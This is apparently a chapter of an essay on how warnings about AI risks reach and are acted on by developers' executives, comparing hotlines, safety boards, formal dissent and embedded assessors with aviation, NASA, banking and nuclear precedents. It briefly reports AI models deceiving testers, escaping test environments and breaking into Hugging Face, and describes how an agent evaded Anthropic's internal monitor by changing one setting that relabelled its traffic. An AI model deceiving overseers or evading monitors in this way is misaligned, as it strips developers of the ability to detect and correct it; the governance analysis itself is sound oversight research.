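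Secrecy is another obstacle, because a report may describe a training method that rivals would like to copy, or a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon. Aviation faced a milder version of this problem after September 11, 2001, when NASA began receiving reports about security incidents. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that these reports were so sensitive that they needed a separate route. For AI, analysts with security clearance could read the full report and send the details only to the company concerned, while everyone else received a general lesson. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR suggests that the company would also have to agree in advance on what its staff may send.

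NASA's alerts are useful because the FAA and the airports have the knowledge and authority to act on them. The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, so an alert about the tester's model would probably go back to the company that built it. Even then, the alert would not include the team lead's 9% figure, and someone outside the company would have a copy.

A guardian at an AI developer seems the easiest of the four to try, since it needs no new law and would suit a tester who isn't sure her finding matters. The guardian couldn't judge the transcripts, but could ask the head of safety why the recommendation to hold the release had disappeared. The case for a guardian would be weaker if the guardian's pay and promotion depended on the chief executive.

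### What reports could not do over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A helicopter route along the Potomac ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, sets out the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

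Warnings had already arrived from pilots and controllers. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through their airlines' reporting programme, and there were more reports in NASA's system and others. A working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013 and raised the idea again in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they didn't adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" on its charts referred to movements on the ground.

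The FAA also had software that automatically flagged risky encounters, which should have made it less dependent on people's willingness to speak up. It flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. Six weeks after the accident, the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts.

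Discounting was only part of the problem, because some people also withheld information. Some FAA staff feared retaliation, and the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes testimony that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The Army's pilots had some other reason, which investigators may not have identified. Investigators found that pilots in their brigade felt free to raise concerns but had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision, which shows that protection from punishment isn't always enough to get people to file reports.

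But the FAA had received enough reports to have known of the danger, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had flattered its managers. The agency had stopped treating close calls as a reason to change the route, much as NASA had come to accept damaged O-rings.

A rough calculation shows how little a channel can do about a reader like this. In the earlier example, a second route raised a warning's chance of arriving from 41% to 79%. Suppose the chief executive acts on only one in ten of the warnings that arrive:

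- With one route, the company acts on about 4% of all warnings.
- With two routes, it acts on about 8%.
- With one route and a chief executive who acts on half, it acts on about 20%.

If the chief executive already acts on eight in ten, the second route raises the figure from 33% to 63%. A new channel therefore helps most at a company whose leader already listens, and least at one whose leader is susceptible to flattery.

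Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting depends on people believing a report will produce a meaningful response. In the European Commission's evaluation, 23 of 25 industry representatives at a workshop said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities, and the Commission thought this lack of feedback made people less motivated to report. A developer that opens a hotline but never responds to reports may soon stop receiving them, which is what some executives want.

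A channel can still make it easier to see when executives discount warnings. Investigators could count the 85 close calls because pilots had filed dated reports in a system that the FAA's managers did not control. Before an accident, a board could ask for a similar list showing each alert, the date it reached the chief executive and what he did about it.

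## Who can stop a decision: independent safety authority and formal dissent

Suppose the tester's warning reaches the chief executive word for word, and he reads it and launches anyway. A hotline can't help at that point, but someone who can refuse to sign off on the launch might, as might a rule that he must answer objections in writing, or a habit of listening before he decides.

In the earlier example, 41% of warnings reached a chief executive who acted on one in ten of them. If a committee saw the same warnings, judged them independently and stepped in on half of those he would have ignored, the company would act on about 23% of all warnings (0.41 × 0.55) instead of 4%. Adding a second reporting route raised the figure only to 8%. Much of the committee's effect depends on whether it does judge independently.

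### Engineers with their own chain of command

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended that shuttle managers, who were also responsible for cost and schedule, no longer decide when to waive technical requirements. Instead, an independent authority funded by NASA headquarters would control the technical requirements and rule on every waiver. NASA set up this authority under its chief engineer, and in 2006 reorganised it into separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and crew health.

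A manager who wants to fly with a damaged part now needs the agreement of an engineer whose pay and promotion the manager does not control. If they disagree, the decision goes up both chains of command. Staff who lose an argument can accept the decision, record their disagreement but support it, or dissent formally, which requires the next level up to consider the dispute.

The arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the shuttle Discovery's next launch because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the risk was to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials accepted that the crew could do this. Discovery flew on July 4 and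 returned safely.

The safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as the flights before Challenger didn't prove the O-rings were sound. But he knew who objected and why, whereas Jesse Moore approved Challenger's launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. NASA's design is still limited because the two chains meet at the administrator, who can discount the warnings.

### Banks whose risk officers had power

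Banks allow something closer to a statistical test, because there are many of them and the financial crisis hit them all at once. A bank's chief risk officer monitors how much the whole bank could lose.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's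 shares on the worst 5% of trading days.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly did not predict better results, and some predicted worse ones.

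Neither result proves that the risk officer prevented the losses. A cautious board may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid bad mortgages. If so, a reckless bank that copied the reporting line would gain little. Ellul and Yerramilli's use of the previous year's score helps establish the order of events but doesn't rule out this explanation. The crisis was also a single event, and a bank's losses are easier to count than the harm from an AI model.

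Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lacked this protection. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS replied that an outside review had found no merit in his claims. By then the bank had needed a government-backed rescue, but that doesn't settle why it dismissed him.

An outsider could apply part of Ellul and Yerramilli's score to an AI developer. The ratio of the head of safety's pay to the chief executive's would be hard to interpret where founders hold most of their wealth in shares. But it would help to know who can dismiss the head of safety, and whether the head of safety speaks to the board without the chief executive present.

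### Dissent that a regulator must answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, lets any employee file a written "differing professional opinion" against an agency position. A small panel of staff reviews it, and the employee can suggest one of the members. A senior manager then decides and must explain the decision. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

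Michael Peck, formerly the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a formal dissent in July 2013. He argued that new evidence on nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his dissent and, in September 2014, his appeal. It maintained that the plant could withstand shaking from those faults.

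The procedure made identifiable managers give reasons that critics could later check. It didn't stop the plant, and a dissenter who uses it may still be wrong. It also took fourteen months, which is too long for a tester who has three weeks, although an AI developer could run the same steps in days if it had the panel members ready.

Employees give the procedure mixed reviews. In surveys for the agency's inspector general, staff have doubted that it changes outcomes and worried that using it could harm their careers. If so, they have much the same reasons to stay silent as employees elsewhere, futility and fear. Even with a formal right to dissent, someone still has to object first, in writing and under their own name.

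### Critics by appointment

A company can avoid that problem by appointing a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the group's preferred plan. Schwenk (1990) combined the experiments on this technique in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. In a typical experiment, some participants got an expert's recommendation, and others got the recommendation with a critique of its assumptions. Overall, people who got the critique made better decisions than those who got only the recommendation. A more elaborate method, in which somebody presents a complete rival plan, did not show as clear an advantage.

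The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone assigned to disagree could replace a sincere dissenter. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had small groups discuss a legal case. In some groups one member sincerely disagreed, while in others a member argued the same position because the researchers had assigned the role. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the advocate really held the view.

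The two findings don't conflict, since Schwenk compared having a critic with having none. An appointed critic is probably better than no critic and worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. Both sets of experiments used people whose careers weren't at stake, and neither measured whether an executive changed a decision he was attached to.

The difference between an assigned devil's advocate and a real dissenter matters at an AI developer because a chief executive can tell himself that the advocate is only doing a job, as he can with a red team. The role might be better used to protect someone who already has doubts. But Nemeth and colleagues' result suggests that if the group knows she is playing devil's advocate, it will learn less from her than if she had simply disagreed.

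### Captains who learned to listen

On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. His colleagues mentioned the falling fuel level, but not forcefully enough to make him act. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded with training, now called crew resource management, that teaches captains to ask for information and junior crew to press a concern until somebody answers it.

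Many airlines also teach a version of the two-challenge rule. If the pilot who is flying doesn't respond to two challenges about a dangerous deviation, the other pilot takes the controls. A junior pilot can therefore act without persuading the captain, and the captain knows in advance that not responding means losing the controls.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators and on the flight deck. The reviewers could not establish that it had reduced accidents, partly because accidents are so rare.

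Cockpits suit such training because the captain shares the danger, both pilots get the same facts from the instruments, and they can practise the same emergency many times. None of these conditions apply to the head of an AI company, and someone who disagrees with that person about a deception test can't take over the decision the way a co-pilot can take the controls.

The chief executive of the invented company can still change the order of a meeting so that others give their opinions before he does. Flowers (1977) found in a laboratory test of groupthink that teams proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leaders invited discussion before giving an opinion than when they stated a preference early. Leana (1985) likewise found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives. The chief executive could collect a written probability of serious deception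 from each member of the advisory group, read them all aloud, and then give his own. This would take perhaps ten minutes and would draw out opinions that staff might otherwise suppress to conform, but he could still listen courteously to them all and give them a weight of 0.1.

### Who can overrule whom at the AI developers

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and, under the *Preparedness Framework*, can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also decide without the group. They still gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee, far more than any other company they scored, but 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, OpenAI rotates the group's leadership in one-year terms and had made Sandhini Agarwal, a company veteran, its chair. A one-year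 term gives the chair less time to grow close to the executives, but she will also soon need another job from them.

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can reverse a release decision. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the company's restructuring, reports that the committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times" when it formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

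This is the best public evidence that a safety body at an AI developer can stop a launch, but it is limited. Kolter didn't say which models these were or what worried the committee, and management accepted the request at once, so the case doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

Not For Private Gain also gives reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the Foundation oversees. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. It also couldn't tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face breach.

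Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, has been the company's Responsible Scaling Officer since 2024 and shares release decisions with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and gave the company the top mark for having such an officer, but they couldn't tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. This matters because someone who helps approve a launch is badly placed to review it afterwards.

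The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that Stelling and colleagues scored also gave them the right to see safety reports and comment on changes to its rules. They have no published power to halt a particular model. If they thought the chief executive was ignoring warnings, they would have to work through the directors they elect. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

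Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to describe. An early 2025 version of its safety framework listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council as examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". They gave the company 12% for risk governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. People outside the company can't check whether these bodies include a council with real authority, though one may exist.

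| Body | Who appoints it | What it can do | Who can overrule it | Known to have delayed a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommend safeguards, delay or more research | The chief executive | Its advice is not public |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Demand information, reverse a decision, halt a release | Probably only the Foundation's full board | Yes, two formal requests |
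| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Decide on a release jointly with the chief executive | Not clear from the public policy | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Elect a majority of directors | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers | No |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Review safety plans | Google's executives | No |

A "no" in the last column may only mean that nobody has spoken publicly. Kolter's two requests became known because a lawyer asked him about them under oath.

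### Assessors inside the building

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. An embedded assessment is a review by outsiders who work inside a developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites precedents in other industries. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present.

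The first trial at an AI developer took place in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. An agent could escape the monitor altogether by changing one setting, which relabelled its traffic. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A company will readily act on a problem that takes a day to fix, so we can infer little from this about how it would treat an outsider's advice to postpone a launch. METR's report doesn't describe any procedure for cases in which Anthropic declines to act.

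Charnock and colleagues recommend a ladder of escalation:

1. The assessors report to a senior employee whom the company has made formally responsible for safety and for overseeing its response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, once such arrangements mature, the assessors write to a government body.

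They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, from which the company could remove secrets but not embarrassing findings. They don't say how serious a concern must be to move up a step. That is a large gap, because people who want to avoid a confrontation can decide that a finding isn't serious enough.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive all the findings,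 unredacted.

That last provision could be more useful than the public report for the invented tester's finding. Directors would read an account by people who don't work for the chief executive, and no team lead could choose whether they saw the 75% or the 9%. But the route covers disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions of the work. Transluce has no power to hold a release, and its agreement prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

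Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can explain publicly how the terms limited their work, but they can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes their assurance that OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

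In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

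The rule on conversations has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep confidential methods from leaking through informal chats. But it also makes outsiders in the building much less useful to a frightened employee. A tester who wants to mention a discarded finding would have to do it with her employer's knowledge, only weeks after OpenAI dismissed Korbak in a dispute over his contact with METR.

### Captured, ignored or used as cover

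An overseer who works beside the same people every day comes to see things as they do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, having off-site colleagues review their findings, and making assessors wait before taking a job with the developer, as nuclear and banking regulators do. These measures are harder to apply in AI because so few people have the expertise. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

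Directors can also come to share the executive's view without any ill intent. Suppose the committee in the opening example adopts his view nine times in ten and otherwise judges for itself. The share of warnings the company acts on then falls from 23% to about 6%, barely better than with no committee, even though the committee's formal powers are unchanged.

Flattery can also work on overseers. If a chief executive praises a director's insight, the director may be slower to ask for the transcripts. Park and colleagues found plenty of flattery between directors and chief executives, though it was mostly directors flattering chief executives.

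A safety body can even make warnings easier to discount. An executive who wants to launch can answer critics by saying that the advisory group reviewed the model, without mentioning that it recommended waiting. Staff may raise fewer concerns because they assume the committee will catch anything serious, while the committee may assume that nothing is wrong if staff haven't raised concerns. Charnock and colleagues make a related point about outside reviews, which can create a false sense of security if the public learns only that one took place. A company that can choose when to invite assessors may also invite them when it expects a good result.

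A developer could be required to disclose, with a short reason, each time its chief executive overruled the advisory group. The executive could still overrule the group but could not present the decision as having its support. NASA came close to this in 2006, when reporters knew within days that the chief engineer and the head of safety had objected. A drawback is that advisers may soften advice they know will become public.

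### What a veto costs

Every veto stops some launches that would have been harmless. Take a company with 20 releases a year, two of which have a serious fault. Suppose that its safety committee delays 80% of the faulty releases and 10% of the good ones, and that each delay lasts three weeks and is long enough to find and fix a real fault:

- It delays 1.6 faulty releases and 1.8 good ones in an average year.
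- The delays add up to about 10 weeks.
- The company pays about 6.4 weeks of delay for each faulty release it catches.

The veto is worth having if a faulty release does more harm than 6.4 weeks of delay. That is plainly true of a flaw that helps somebody make a weapon, but it may not be true of one that annoys users. If the committee is more cautious and delays 40% of the good releases, the threshold rises to 16.5 weeks. Much of the case for independent authority rests on better tests, because they lower this threshold.

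Safeguards short of a veto also require resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. An executive who hears that figure from a product manager and the benefits from a head of safety has to compare a specific number with an uncertain benefit, and he could give the number more weight even if he isn't vain.

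Executives also object that a rival will release a similar model anyway, so a delay sacrifices revenue without making anybody safer. Some developers have written this concern into their rules. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both let themselves judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its policy. The objection has some force when any similar model would pose the same danger, but much less when a model lies to its own testers or breaks out of its test environment, because that hazard is specific to the model and the developer's own systems are the first at risk.

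A narrower power might answer part of the objection. The head of safety could impose a two-week hold that lapses unless the board extends it. One mistaken hold would delay the company by two weeks at most, and the chief executive would have to make his case to the directors only if they wanted to extend it. Some questions might take longer than two weeks to answer, such as whether a model deceives people outside tests. The directors might then have no more evidence at the end of the hold than at the start, and a confident chief executive would be the person best prepared to speak.
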